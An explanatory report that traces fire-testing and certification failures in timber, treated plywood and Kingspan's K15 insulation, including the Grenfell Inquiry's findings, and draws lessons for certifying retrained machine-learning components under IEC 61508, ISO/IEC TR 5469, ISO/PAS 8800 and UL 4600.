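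In the room fire test that APA describes, the laboratory makes a CLT slab of about 2.4 by 4.9 metres with the glue under test and installs it, without gypsum board, as the ceiling of a room. The slab carries a quarter of the bending load that engineers may design for. A gas burner heats the room along a set temperature curve, which the laboratory first calibrates with a slab covered in gypsum board. The slab must carry its load for 240 minutes. After 150 minutes, when the burner's fire is in its cooling phase, no sensor near the ceiling may read more than 510 °C, because a higher reading would mean that the fire had grown again.

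The test does not specify which glues manufacturers can use. WoodWorks' *Standards and Testing Ensuring Adhesive Performance in Mass Timber Buildings* quotes the standard's stated intent to exclude any glue that lets the char fall off and the fire regrow. Hoehler, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Fire Safety Challenges of Tall Wood Buildings*, had likewise concluded that CLT needs heat-resistant glue. However, the test represents only one severe fire in one size of room, and APA warns that it does not include every factor that matters in an actual fire.

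Researchers have since burned larger rooms made with the newer panels. *Fire Safe implementation of visible mass timber in tall buildings* (Brandon, Sjöström and colleagues, 2020) reports five four-hour tests on timber that met the current US product standards. The area of bare timber was up to twice the floor area. Alam, Su and colleagues describe five Canadian tests in a two-storey building, also without sprinklers or firefighting. These tests varied the covering over the timber, the ventilation and the amount of fuel.

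The three new construction types entered the International Building Code in 2021, eleven years after APA's committee first met, with maximum heights of 18, 12 and 9 storeys. The code requires CLT in these buildings to meet the revised standard. A developer can now build a twelve-storey timber building without seeking special approval. But the new glue test applies only to panels certified to the 2018 edition or later, so buildings made with earlier panels keep their original glue.

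### Treated plywood in place of parapets

In a row of townhouses, a fire wall separates each house from the next. If the wall stops at the roof, a fire can spread over it through the sheathing, the boards under the roof covering. Codes therefore required the wall to extend above the roof as a parapet.

Some codes later allowed builders to leave out the parapet if they used fire-retardant-treated plywood for the 4 feet (1.2 metres) of sheathing at the wall. LeVan and Collet (1989), in *Choosing and Applying Fire-Retardant-Treated Plywood and Lumber for Roof Designs*, date this change to 1979 in the model code of the Building Officials and Code Administrators, and to 1982 in that of the Southern Building Code Congress. Treated plywood was light and cheap, and workers could cut and nail it on site. Its use in place of parapets rose sharply.

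The model codes themselves allowed treated plywood in place of a parapet, so local officials did not have to judge the substitution building by building. The codes still relied on a judgement that the plywood was equivalent to a parapet in stopping fire at the wall, but that judgement covered a whole class of products. Each manufacturer had its own formula, which it kept secret from the public but filed with an inspection agency. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, manufacturers introduced formulas that absorbed less moisture from the air, and these could also be used in roofs if they passed the fire test.

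That test, ASTM E84, measures how fast flames travel along a sample in a tunnel 25 feet (7.6 metres) long. The scale runs from 0 for a non-combustible ceramic board to 100 for red oak, and treated wood must score 25 or less. For structural uses, the laboratory continues the test for another 20 minutes, and the flames must not advance more than 10.5 feet (3.2 metres) beyond the burner.

The agencies that evaluated fire performance did not evaluate strength, although the industry knew that treatment weakens wood somewhat. Until 1983, the American Plywood Association (now APA) advised designers to reduce the plywood's strength values by a sixth and its stiffness values by a tenth. These reductions allowed for the initial loss from treatment, but nobody had foreseen that some products would keep losing strength after installation. After 1983, the association referred designers to the companies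 that treated the plywood.

### How the roofs failed

Fire retardants lower the temperature at which wood starts to break down. Wood that breaks down at a lower temperature turns mostly to char and gives off less flammable vapour. Acids are especially effective. They speed up hydrolysis, a reaction in which water splits the carbohydrates that give wood much of its strength.

The reaction that helped the plywood pass its fire test can also occur slowly in a roof heated by the sun, weakening the wood. According to LeVan and Collet, the plywood can reach 77 °C where it touches the roof covering. Some retardants produce acid at such temperatures, well below those of a fire, and the acid attacks the wood. Moisture from rain during construction, or from kitchens and bathrooms below, generally speeds up the damage, although its exact role was still uncertain in 1989.

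The worst-affected plywood turned dark and brittle and crumbled easily, and roofs sagged. The damage looked much like rot, and telling the two apart required a laboratory check for fungus. The severely damaged roofs that LeVan and Collet knew of had been in service for three to eight years, and some had to be replaced.

In 1989 they described such failures as infrequent relative to the amount of treated wood in use. But the plywood laid since 1982 had then been in place for less than eight years. *Thermal Degradation of Fire-Retardant-Treated Plywood* (2002), from the US Forest Service's Forest Products Laboratory, later estimated that about 750,000 homes in multi-family buildings had roofing problems from failed plywood between 1985 and 1995, but it gives no figure for the cost of replacement. By 1989 the problem was serious enough for the National Association of Home Builders to set up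 a task force that offered the association's members legal assistance.

Most of the failures involved the newer, less absorbent formulas. LeVan and Collet cautioned that the change of formula might not have been to blame, because manufacturers introduced the new formulas at about the time the codes began to allow plywood in place of parapets. More treated plywood was going into hot roofs, and most of it used the new formulas.

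Later experiments pointed to heat and to particular chemicals. In the Forest Products Laboratory's *Effects of Fire Retardant Treatments on Wood Strength at Elevated Temperatures*, every retardant tested made wood lose strength faster, and inorganic phosphates had the greatest effect. Even untreated wood suffered permanent damage at 82 °C. The laboratory's *Durability of Fire-Retardant-Treated Wood* (1998) adds that the chemicals are stable for short periods at up to about 150 °C, but that the limit for long exposure may be only 54 to 66 °C. Treated wood had performed well for nearly 50 years in structures that stayed below 38 °C, but that record was not evidence of how it would perform in hot roofs.

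### The ageing tests

The Forest Products Laboratory worked on the problem from 1988 to 1999. One early programme used about 7,000 specimens to compare six retardant chemicals at four temperatures, two moisture levels and eight exposure times. In *Thermal Degradation of Fire-Retardant-Treated Plywood*, Winandy, LeVan and colleagues developed a procedure for screening new treatments before anyone used them on a roof.

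This research led to three national standards. ASTM D5516 sets out a test for how heat affects the strength of treated plywood, and D5664 does the same for treated lumber. D6305 gives engineers a way to calculate the factor by which they adjust the plywood's design strength. According to ASTM, which publishes the standards, the calculation combines the results of strength tests after exposure to heat with computer-generated temperature records for roofs in a wide variety of climates.

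An accelerated ageing test relies on the fact that many chemical reactions go faster at higher temperatures in a predictable way. The usual formula is the Arrhenius equation:

k(T) = A · exp(−E / RT)

Here k is the rate of the reaction, T is the absolute temperature and R is the gas constant. A and E depend on the reaction, and researchers can estimate them by measuring how fast strength falls at several temperatures. If E were 100 kilojoules per mole (an invented figure), the reaction would run nearly six times as fast at 66 °C as at 50 °C, so about nine weeks in an oven at 66 °C would do as much damage as a year at a constant 50 °C.

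A roof's temperature keeps changing, so the engineer adds up the damage. In the simplest version, if a roof spends t₁ hours at temperature T₁, t₂ hours at T₂ and so on, the fraction of strength left is

S / S₀ = exp(−[k(T₁)t₁ + k(T₂)t₂ + …])

The hottest hours age a roof far more than the rest, so two roofs with the same average temperature can age at different rates. The laboratory therefore recorded temperatures in matched attics in Mississippi and Wisconsin.

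Accelerated tests can mislead if the oven is hot enough to cause reactions that hardly occur on a roof. Slower tests at realistic temperatures provide a check. For *Effects of Fire Retardant Treatments After 18 Months of Exposure at 150°F*, Winandy kept small pieces of southern pine at 66 °C for a year and a half to measure how quickly they lost strength. The laboratory also developed models that predict how much service life an existing roof has left.

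These tests came too late for the roofs already in place. In 1989, LeVan and Collet could only advise builders to ventilate attics, use light-coloured roofing, ask suppliers how their product behaved in heat, and choose another product if a supplier could not answer. They advised owners of treated roofs that might overheat to inspect them often and replace any weakened plywood.

### What the plywood shares with data shift

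CLT and treated plywood had similar gaps in their testing. The CLT standard covered panel strength but did not require a test of the glue in a room fire. The plywood had to pass a fire test, but nobody had to show that it would stay strong after years of heat. In both cases, heat damaged a property that had been tested only under milder conditions, if at all.

The outcomes differed partly because of who asked for evidence, and when. A committee considering much taller timber buildings wanted to know what would happen in the worst fire, and it had the answer before it changed the height limit. The codes allowed the plywood substitution first, and the research on heat followed the failures. Yet much of the necessary knowledge existed before the first parapet substitution, in 1979. LeVan and Collet cite a 1963 source for the roof temperature of 77 °C and a 1967 study that found the temperature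 at which treated wood begins to degrade depends on the chemical. Today's alternative-materials clause lists strength and durability as well as fire safety, so an official applying it would have reason to ask about ageing. But the list does not supply a test, and the standard ageing tests did not exist in 1979.

The plywood failures resemble data shift because they came from the conditions of use. A sheet could match the approved sample exactly, pass factory inspection and still fail on a roof. In the notation from the first section, the approval rested on R(f₀, P₀), the risk of the original product under test conditions, while the roof depended on R(f₀, P₁), the same product's risk in use. A press camera with a frozen model could fail in the same way under dimmer lamps, even if its software file matched the approved one.

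But five hot summers on the roof changed the chemistry of the plywood itself, and cooling the attic would not restore its strength. The camera's parameters stay the same, so putting back the old lamps should restore its old miss rate.

The plywood's decay also depended mainly on temperature, moisture, the chemical and time, all of which engineers can measure, so they could reproduce years of damage in an oven and calculate what would happen in another climate. The camera has no comparable equation. Running it for nine weeks without a break, or in a hotter room, would not reveal that it misses grey gloves, because its errors depend on what is in front of it. The nearest equivalent to an ageing test would be a set of deliberately difficult photographs, with dim light, unusual gloves and dirty lenses. Such a test is worth requiring, but it covers only the conditions someone thought to include.

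Treated plywood also showed some visible signs of deterioration, since it often darkened and the roof could sag. A camera that has begun to miss hands looks the same as before, so only monitoring its results would reveal the change.

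## An insulation board that changed after its fire test

Kingspan changed how it made Kooltherm K15, an insulation board for external walls, after a fire test, whereas the treated plywood had decayed on the roof after officials approved it. In 2005 a wall containing K15 met the criteria in a large fire test. The next year Kingspan altered the board's chemistry, manufacture and foil covering but kept its name, and the company went on using the 2005 result until 2020.

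The history is public because a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people in June 2017 and led to a public inquiry. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry obtained internal emails, questioned manufacturers and certifiers, and set out the evidence in its *Phase 2 Report* (2024). The fire spread so fast mainly because of the tower's aluminium panels with polyethylene cores, which a company other than Kingspan made. Kingspan says K15 made up about 5 percent of the insulation bought for the tower and that the contractors used it without its knowledge. The Inquiry examined K15 closely because Kingspan's marketing of it had drawn a competitor, Celotex, which supplied most of the tower's insulation, into similar dishonesty.

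### A test of a whole wall

K15 is a combustible phenolic foam with foil on both faces. Builders fix it behind a rainscreen, an outer layer of panels with a ventilated gap behind it. For buildings over 18 metres tall, the English guidance, Approved Document B, called for insulation of "limited combustibility", a defined class that K15 could never meet. From April 2007, the guidance also allowed combustible insulation if the complete wall had met set criteria in a fire test. This resembled an alternative-materials clause, except that the guidance specified the test.

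That test is BS 8414. The laboratory builds a section of wall several metres high, including the insulation, panels, fixings and cavity barriers, which are strips that seal the wall's cavity during a fire. It then lights a fire at the base and measures temperatures further up. Part 1 of the standard covers walls backed by masonry, and Part 2 covers walls on steel frames. A separate document, BR 135, sets the pass criteria.

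The result applies only to the complete wall tested, not to the insulation or any other single part, because the parts affect one another. In a February 2014 test of a wall with Celotex insulation, the outer panels distorted and pulled away, so the cavity barriers had nothing to seal against and stopped working. Panel size, fixing method and gap width can also change how the fire behaves. Similarly, a test of a complete press installation would cover the model together with its lens, lamps and stopping mechanism, and the vendor could not transfer the result to the same model on another press.

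### The 2005 test and the new board

The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a testing laboratory, burned the K15 wall on 31 May 2005. The outer layer was non-combustible cement board of a kind that nobody would install as cladding. Kingspan wanted the board to represent non-combustible panels in general. Ivor Meredith, the Kingspan project leader who arranged the test, told the Inquiry that BRE had suggested it could write a further report extending a pass to other such panels. BRE's Sarah Colwell denied this. The Inquiry found Meredith more credible, but BRE never wrote the report. In January 2008 Meredith told managers that BRE was "adamant that approval only applies to what is tested".

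By then Kingspan had been telling customers for more than two years that K15 itself had passed. A flyer from January 2006 described the board as "awarded certification to BS 8414-1", although BS 8414 is a test method and nothing can be certified to it. Kingspan withdrew the flyer after BRE complained, but kept making the claim in milder words.

The board on sale from September 2006 was a different product, although two witnesses thought Kingspan had continued to make the old one until about August 2007. Kingspan had changed the foam's ingredients and its blowing agent, the substance that forms the bubbles, to improve insulation and speed up production. It also switched to foil with small perforations. The foil's manufacturer had warned Kingspan in July 2005 that gases could escape through the holes and burn, making a significant difference in a fire. Malcolm Rochefort, the technical director,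 thought the perforations insignificant because they took up less than 0.5 percent of the surface, and he thought the two boards chemically similar. In April 2008 Meredith reported a small laboratory comparison in which the new board ignited sooner and gave off twice as much heat.

Kingspan's internal procedure for assessing such changes included fire tests, but it did not delay the sale of the new board. Philip Heath, the responsible manager, signed off the fire section in February 2008, more than a year after the board went on sale. Heath and Meredith explained that a signature meant the work was "in hand", not that it was finished.

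| BS 8414 test | Board | Outer panels and backing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2005 | Old K15 | Cement board, masonry | Met the criteria |
| 20 December 2007 | New K15 | Solid aluminium, steel frame | Failed |
| 9 April 2008 | New K15 | Rendered board, steel frame | Failed |
| 24 April 2008 | New K15 | Solid aluminium, steel frame | Failed |
| 6 June 2008 | New K15 | Rendered board, steel frame | Failed |
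| 7 January 2014 | Uncertain | High-pressure laminate, steel frame | Failed |
| 19 March 2014 | Trial version | High-pressure laminate, steel frame | Failed |
| 7 July 2014 | Another trial version | Terracotta tiles, steel frame | Met the criteria |

Meredith described the December 2007 test as a "raging inferno" in a report. BRE stopped the test early because the laboratory was in danger of catching fire. Meredith also wrote that the new K15 had burned "on its own steam" and behaved very differently from the old version.

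That wall also had different panels and a different frame from the one in 2005, so its failure does not prove that the new foam was worse. Rochefort and Heath made this argument to the Inquiry, and it is reasonable for any single test. But Kingspan had credited the pass to the board while blaming the failures on other parts of the wall. The small laboratory comparison of the boards alone also suggested that the new one was worse.

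In June 2008 Rochefort wrote to colleagues that "we can't carry on providing something that we know fails a fire test". Kingspan did not suspend sales or warn customers, and no wall with the new board had a BR 135 classification until June 2015.

In the notation of the first section, the 2005 test measured R(f₀, P₀), the risk of the old board in a masonry wall with cement panels. Customers were installing the new board, f₁, in walls P₁ with other panels and often a steel frame. Kingspan's claim therefore extrapolated from the old board to the new one and from the tested wall to other walls, without test evidence for either step.

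### The British Board of Agrément certificate

The British Board of Agrément (BBA) is a commercial certifier of building products. Like ICC-ES in the United States, it audits production after approving a product. John Albon, its former head of approvals, told the Inquiry that once the BBA has certified a product, it continues to accept the test data on the understanding that the formulation stays unchanged "from that point onwards".

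This arrangement does not cover changes made between the test and the certificate. Kingspan had its wall tested in 2005, changed the K15 board in 2006 and got its first BBA certificate in October 2008. An auditor who checked production after that would have been comparing the changed board with itself rather than with the board tested in 2005.

Kingspan's contract with the BBA required it to report changes to the product and any new information about its suitability. Kingspan did not tell the BBA that the board from the 2005 test was obsolete, or that four walls with the new board had failed their tests. Heath and a colleague, Gareth Mills, said they had thought the BBA knew of the change from its audits and quality plans. The Inquiry found no trace of the change in the BBA's documents and noted that the BBA had not audited K15 before certifying it. The BBA had not made an initial site assessment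 for K15 either, apparently because it was satisfied with Kingspan's quality standards on other products. Heath and Mills said Kingspan had not considered the failed tests relevant to the certificate.

The BBA also let Kingspan influence the wording. Its first draft allowed K15 only in buildings with no storey more than 18 metres above the ground. In the published certificate, the BBA dropped that limit and advised anyone planning a taller building to consult Kingspan, the certificate holder. It copied word for word a Kingspan sentence claiming that "the product" met the BR 135 criteria. It also used text from a Kingspan brochure to give K15 a Class 0 rating, which describes how a surface behaves in a fire. The relevant tests on file dated from 1991 to 2003, and none involved the new board.

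BBA witnesses conceded that they had no evidence for the Class 0 rating. The certificate also stated that the boards would not contribute to the early stages of a fire. Christopher Hunt, who had approved the certificate, was not sure what scientific basis that statement had.

In December 2008 the BBA tried to correct the certificate by proposing to add that the test applied to one specific construction on masonry. Heath told colleagues to "let the file gather dust". The amended certificate probably appeared in July 2013, and a clearer version followed that December. In January 2015 NHBC, the country's largest private building control body, asked why the wording had changed. The BBA replied that only the emphasis had changed and the scope of approval was the same, but NHBC did not accept this. The corrections concerned the wall, and readers still could not learn from them that the tested board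 was obsolete.

### The LABC certificate

Local Authority Building Control (LABC) represents the building control departments of councils in England and Wales. Under its approval scheme, one council assesses a product, a second check follows, and every other council is supposed to accept the certificate without repeating the work. In May 2009 LABC certified, incorrectly on both counts, that K15 "can be considered a material of limited combustibility" and that it was suitable for buildings over 18 metres.

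Herefordshire council made the assessment because it was close to the factory. Its surveyor, David Jones, had no specific training in fire testing and had never dealt with the rules for tall buildings, since the county had no buildings over 18 metres. Jones said that someone at LABC had assured him by telephone that the BBA certificate needed no further checking. LABC rejected this account as contrary to its practice, but the Inquiry believed Jones. He worked from the certificate, a Kingspan brochure and a meeting with Kingspan staff, and did not read the test reports that the certificate listed. The review group asked only why LABC was approving K15 as a system when it was a product, and nobody appears to have answered.

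The brochure, the BBA certificate and the LABC certificate now contained the same claims because the BBA had copied from Kingspan and LABC had relied on both. A building official might reasonably have taken the three documents as independent confirmation, but the only successful BS 8414 test behind them was the one on the old board. When LABC issued a new certificate in 2013, it cited its own 2009 summary, the BBA's 2008 certificate and a newer brochure.

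Within days of getting the first LABC certificate, Heath told colleagues to stop fire testing K15. In September 2009, a director of Rockwool, which makes non-combustible insulation, complained to LABC. Barry Turner, LABC's director of technical policy, dismissed the complaint as coming from a competitor and defended the certificate without rereading it. By August 2014, LABC knew that Kingspan's test evidence did not seem to support its claims. LABC still extended the certificate through the autumn, while preparing a quotation to certify up to 30 other Kingspan products. That December, Meredith warned LABC that it might be hard to get approval for that business if the next K15 certificate did not come soon.

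David Ewing of LABC said LABC had not responded to this threat, but accepted that the extensions had treated Kingspan preferentially. LABC also admitted the 2009 wording on fire was technically incorrect. The Inquiry attributed Kingspan's conduct to dishonesty and both certifiers' conduct to serious incompetence. It also thought the certifiers had compromised their independence by negotiating the wording with the manufacturer.

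### Trial boards and the withdrawal of the reports

By late 2013 NHBC and the façade consultancy Wintech were both pressing Kingspan for test evidence, so it began a new series of tests. After the January 2014 test failed, the staff involved did not think a wall containing the K15 then on sale could pass. For the March test they used a trial foam with a different blowing agent and thicker foil without perforations, but the wall still failed. In July they used another trial board, with foil perforated on one side only, and the wall passed.

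There was evidence that Meredith had arranged for the "trial" labels to be removed before the boards reached BRE. BRE's reports describe the material only as "K15 Kooltherm insulation board". Kingspan then used the July result to promote the standard K15, although it never sold the tested version.

Desktop studies, in which a consultant judges from existing tests how an untested wall would perform, spread the old results further. NHBC noticed that it kept receiving the same study with small changes for each project. In July 2016 it decided that certain common walls containing K15 no longer needed a study. The Inquiry objected that NHBC was drawing inferences from studies that were themselves inferences. NHBC withdrew this guidance two weeks after the Grenfell fire.

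Kingspan withdrew three BS 8414 reports in October 2020, one from 2005 and two from 2014. In *Retraction of three tests carried out on Kingspan K15 insulation* (2021), the UK housing ministry (MHCLG) asked fire safety professionals and building control bodies to find and revisit any assessment that relied on those reports. They also had to establish which of several versions of K15 each building contained, and would probably need Kingspan's help. Kingspan told BRE that it had retested all three combinations with the K15 then on sale.

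Kingspan now says that it should have repeated the 2005 test with the new board and made clear that the 2014 tests involved research versions. It describes parts of the early certificates as "capable of being misunderstood". The Inquiry found that Kingspan had deliberately deceived the market, and the internal emails make an innocent explanation hard to believe. Kingspan also says that none of these failings contributed to the Grenfell fire, and that the final report shows that the type of insulation did not matter. The Inquiry's first report found that the foam boards behind the panels contributed to the spread of the flames, though the panels were the main cause.

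### The cladding panels on Grenfell Tower

The BBA also certified the panels, Arconic's Reynobond 55 PE, in January 2008. Fabricators can rivet these panels flat to a frame or fold them into cassettes that hang from rails, the form used on Grenfell Tower. A French laboratory tested both forms for Arconic in December 2004, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024). The cassettes did much worse, and Arconic did not give the BBA that result.

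In July 2006 Arconic's UK sales representative told senior colleagues that the company had been giving customers certificates for other products to see whether that would keep them happy. A rule requiring Arconic to report changes to its panels would not have revealed the cassette result. The BBA needed a record of every test, including those the manufacturer preferred not to mention.

### Reform in the United Kingdom

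Existing UK regulations cover only about a third of construction products, those with a designated standard, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *Construction products reform white paper published*. MHCLG's *Construction Products Reform White Paper*, published on 25 February 2026, proposes to bring in the rest by requiring them to meet a general safety requirement. The Fire Protection Association's *Consultation open on construction products reform white paper* lists risk assessment, accurate product information, traceability and record keeping among the requirement's main elements.

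The white paper also proposes licences for the bodies that test and certify products, and a single construction regulator with stronger powers, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Construction products reform white paper and general safety requirement consultation* (2026). Anyone who breaches the safety requirement could face unlimited fines and up to two years in prison.

None of this was in force in late 2026. MHCLG aimed to introduce regulations by the end of the year and bring them into force in late 2027, according to its *Consultation on the General Safety Requirement for Construction Products* (2026), which closed on 20 May. On 7 December the government opened an independent review of the building safety regime under Jennifer Rubin, which will take evidence until 17 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *UK Opens Building Safety Review as Housing Delivery Faces Scrutiny* (2026).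 The review also covers the oversight of construction products.

Traceability would help owners find out which version of K15 is in their walls, and licensing would give the regulator some control over certifiers. But a licensed certifier could repeat the BBA's mistake unless the rules also tie each certificate to the exact product tested.

### Controls that would have caught the change

K15 kept its name and certificates while the product changed. The same could happen with a press camera if the developer retrained its model and kept selling the camera under the old approval. Several controls would have exposed the change in K15, and each can be adapted to a retrained model.

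The BBA's contract already required Kingspan to notify it of relevant changes, but the requirement came two years after the formula changed and left Kingspan to judge what was relevant. For a learned component, the duty to notify should start on the day of the test and cover every retraining. The evaluator, rather than the developer, should decide which changes are too small to report, as ICC-ES's plumbing rules already provide. Rochefort dismissed the perforations because they covered less than 0.5 percent of the foil, but that figure was a poor guide to their effect on safety. A report that retraining had changed a model's parameters by 0.5 percent on average would be an equally poor guide.

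A record of the exact composition of each board BRE burned would have exposed both deceptions. The BBA could have compared the 2005 board with the one on sale in 2008, and anyone could have seen that the 2014 boards were not standard K15. Chemical analysis takes work, and manufacturers like to keep their formulas secret. Identifying a model by its file avoids both problems. A program can calculate the file's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that in practice changes if even one parameter does, and the developer can publish the hash without revealing the model. The laboratory should calculate the hash itself and print it in the test report. The hash should also cover the software that prepares the images and the threshold for stopping the press, since a change to either can also cause missed hands. A different hash shows only that something has changed, so the evaluator still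 has to find out whether the change matters.

Repeat tests on boards bought from a builders' merchant would have revealed the new formula even if Kingspan had reported nothing. Full BS 8414 tests are expensive, but the small comparison of 2008 had already shown the difference in heat. A certifier could use a similar cheap test to decide when to require the full one. For the press camera, comparing the old and new models case by case takes little effort. The evaluator should also keep some photographs that the developer has never seen. Otherwise the developer could train the model to do well on the test, much as Kingspan adapted its board for the 2014 tests.

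An expiry date can force a repeat test, but only if renewal requires new evidence. When the first LABC certificate lapsed in 2012, Meredith wrote that Kingspan would probably need new data. Kingspan had less need for it after August 2013, when LABC issued another certificate based on the old documents. For a learned component, renewal should require a test of the version then in use, on recent images from the places where it operates.

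Access to failed tests would have helped most in 2008, when there had been four failures and only one pass, on a board that was now obsolete. BRE had witnessed all five tests, but a laboratory owes its clients confidentiality. When NHBC asked BRE about Kingspan's latest tests in November 2014, BRE declined to answer specific questions for that reason.

Failed attempts matter even more for a model, because a developer can produce new versions quickly and submit only the one that passes. Suppose none of the versions is good enough, but each has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, a developer who tries eight versions has about a 57 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of getting at least one pass. An evaluator who saw only that pass would have no reason to doubt it. A standard could require developers to register each version with the evaluator before testing it, so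 that the evaluator knows how many attempts came before the pass.

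## What safety-critical software standards say about learned components

The controls that would have exposed the change in K15 depend on a test that an evaluator can repeat, such as lighting a fire under a section of wall. Standards for safety-critical software mostly prescribe development methods instead, and these methods assume that a programmer writes the software.

### Safety integrity levels

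IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that protect people from machinery and industrial plant. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it, and other committees base standards for particular industries on it. The current edition dates from 2010.

A developer first analyses the hazards and defines safety functions, such as stopping the press before a hand reaches it. Each function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on how much it must reduce the risk. Each level corresponds to a range of failure rates.

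| SIL | Functions needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Functions needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The right-hand column applies to the press camera. If a hand came too close once an hour and the camera missed 0.4 percent of hands, as it did in the test described earlier, the camera would fail about 0.004 times an hour, 400 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

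Hardware fails partly at random, and engineers can estimate how often from records of similar parts. Software doesn't wear out, but it fails when it meets an input it would have handled wrongly on its first day. Engineers call this a systematic failure. IEC 61508 therefore uses the SIL to determine how rigorous the development of new software must be, and does not normally require a measured failure rate.

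### Methods written for programmers

Part 3 of the standard, on software, grades development techniques in tables from "highly recommended" to "not recommended" at each SIL. For example, testing every branch of the program and tracing safety requirements into the design are both recommended at SILs 1 and 2 and highly recommended at SILs 3 and 4. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission and get the assessor's agreement.

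These techniques reveal little about a neural network, the kind of learned component the press camera would probably use. The program performs the same arithmetic on every photograph, so a single photograph can execute almost every statement in it, and developers could achieve full coverage without testing a gloved hand.

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), notes that the mature standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. The report attributes the loss of traceability in learned components to the choice of training data, which replaces a written specification. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an identical edition.

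The 2010 tables of IEC 61508 list artificial intelligence as a way of correcting faults while a system is running. They make no recommendation for or against this use at SIL 1 and advise against it at SILs 2 to 4. The entry does not strictly apply to the press camera, which recognises hands and does not correct faults, but an assessor who saw the entry would have little reason to treat the camera leniently.

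Retraining also makes the effects of a change harder to isolate. When developers modify software under IEC 61508, they analyse what the change affects and repeat the relevant checks. With ordinary code, they can often show that changing one module leaves the others unchanged, but retraining can alter every parameter at once. TR 5469 warns that training data added to reduce one risk can also affect how the model handles other risks, and that developers cannot test each effect separately. The five regressions of the retrained press camera could have arisen this way.

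### The classes in TR 5469

TR 5469 classifies AI by its role in a system and by how well existing methods can establish its safety. The roles, or usage levels, run from A1 to D. The table below gives examples of these levels for the press.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make automatic decisions | The camera stops the press |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but makes no automatic decisions | A model warns staff that the lens is dirty |
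| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can make automatic decisions | A model proposes the distance at which the press should stop |
| B2 | Helps to develop a function that makes no automatic decisions | A model suggests test cases for the lens warning |
| C | Works outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model slows the press when workers gather, so emergency stops become rarer |
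| D | Works separately and cannot affect the safety function | A model counts finished parts |

A component is in Class I if developers can build and review it under existing standards. A simple formula with a few parameters, each of which an engineer can check, may qualify. Existing standards cover only part of what a Class II component needs, but additional methods can cover the rest. No adequate methods are known for Class III components. A single product can contain components of different classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I while the network itself is in Class II or III.

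The additional methods include checks on the test data. Developers check that the data contain every dangerous situation from the hazard analysis, the reasonable variations of each, and enough examples. They also check that small changes to an input do not change the result. For the press camera, they would need photographs of hands entering from the left, in different gloves and under different lamps. TR 5469 does not set a number of photographs or a maximum miss rate, so it mostly lists the subjects that acceptance criteria should cover.

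The classification is also somewhat circular. A component belongs in Class II if suitable methods can reduce the risk enough, but an assessor has to examine those methods and their results to know whether the reduction is enough. The press camera's class would therefore depend on much the same judgement as a finding of equivalence.

TR 5469 also describes designs that avoid the problem by having a conventional device supervise the AI. A factory could install a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the press when a hand breaks one, and assign the required SIL to the curtain alone. The camera, at usage level C, could then slow the press as people approached. However, strict limits can leave the AI with little to contribute. If the light curtain already stops the press in time at full speed, the factory may not need the camera.

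### The third edition of IEC 61508

The next edition of IEC 61508 uses these classes. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a notice from the British standards body, gives the draft scope of Part 1. The standard will apply to Class I software, but not to Class III. It will apply to Class II software together with the requirements of a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A note allows the hardware that runs a Class III model to have a SIL, but a factory could not use that SIL as evidence that the model recognises hands.

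IEC closed voting on Part 1 of the new edition on 13 November 2026 but had not published it by the middle of that month. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists the edition as expected in early 2027. IEC's draft of the software part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), still has a mandatory annex on choosing techniques and a clause on modifying software.

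TS 22440 seems to be further behind. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing it together, and Part 1 will turn the subjects of TR 5469 into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, lists AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard AI, and AI tools for developers. Part 3, which contains worked examples, finished its committee-draft vote on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. A committee draft is an early version on which national bodies comment, and it still needs further approval. If IEC 61508 comes out first, it will provide for Class II components before the document they have to satisfy is finished.

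### Road vehicles and the safety case

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, which is adapted from IEC 61508 and deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera failing to recognise a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI to both. It covers safety requirements, data selection, testing, and monitoring once the vehicle is on the road. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can issue before experts have agreed on a full standard.

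Under ISO/PAS 8800, the manufacturer has to build an argument that the AI is safe enough and review that argument as evidence arrives from the road. A retrained model is a new release that needs its own evidence. The manufacturer also has to look for data shift, meaning changes in driving conditions that undermine the old evidence.

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, goes further. It applies to autonomous products such as driverless cars and does not prescribe a technology or a fixed set of development methods. The developer has to write a safety case, and an independent assessor examines it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. For the press camera,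 the main claim might be that it stops the press in time. Smaller claims about lighting, gloves and the speed of the press would support that claim, each backed by test results or other evidence.

UL 4600 allows the model to change, but the developer must then work out which claims the change affects and update the safety case. The developer also defines performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims still hold in use. One indicator for the press camera could be how often a hand reached the light curtain before the camera reacted. If that rate rose after the factory changed its lamps, the claim about lighting would need new evidence, even though the software was the same.

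This flexibility makes the assessor's job harder, because no table states how much evidence is enough. Lee and colleagues note that developers of AI systems often argue that a system is no worse than an existing one that was never formally certified. A building official judging equivalence at least compares the product with construction that the code accepts. The claim "no worse than before" would be weak if the factory's previous safeguard was a supervisor who watched for hands.

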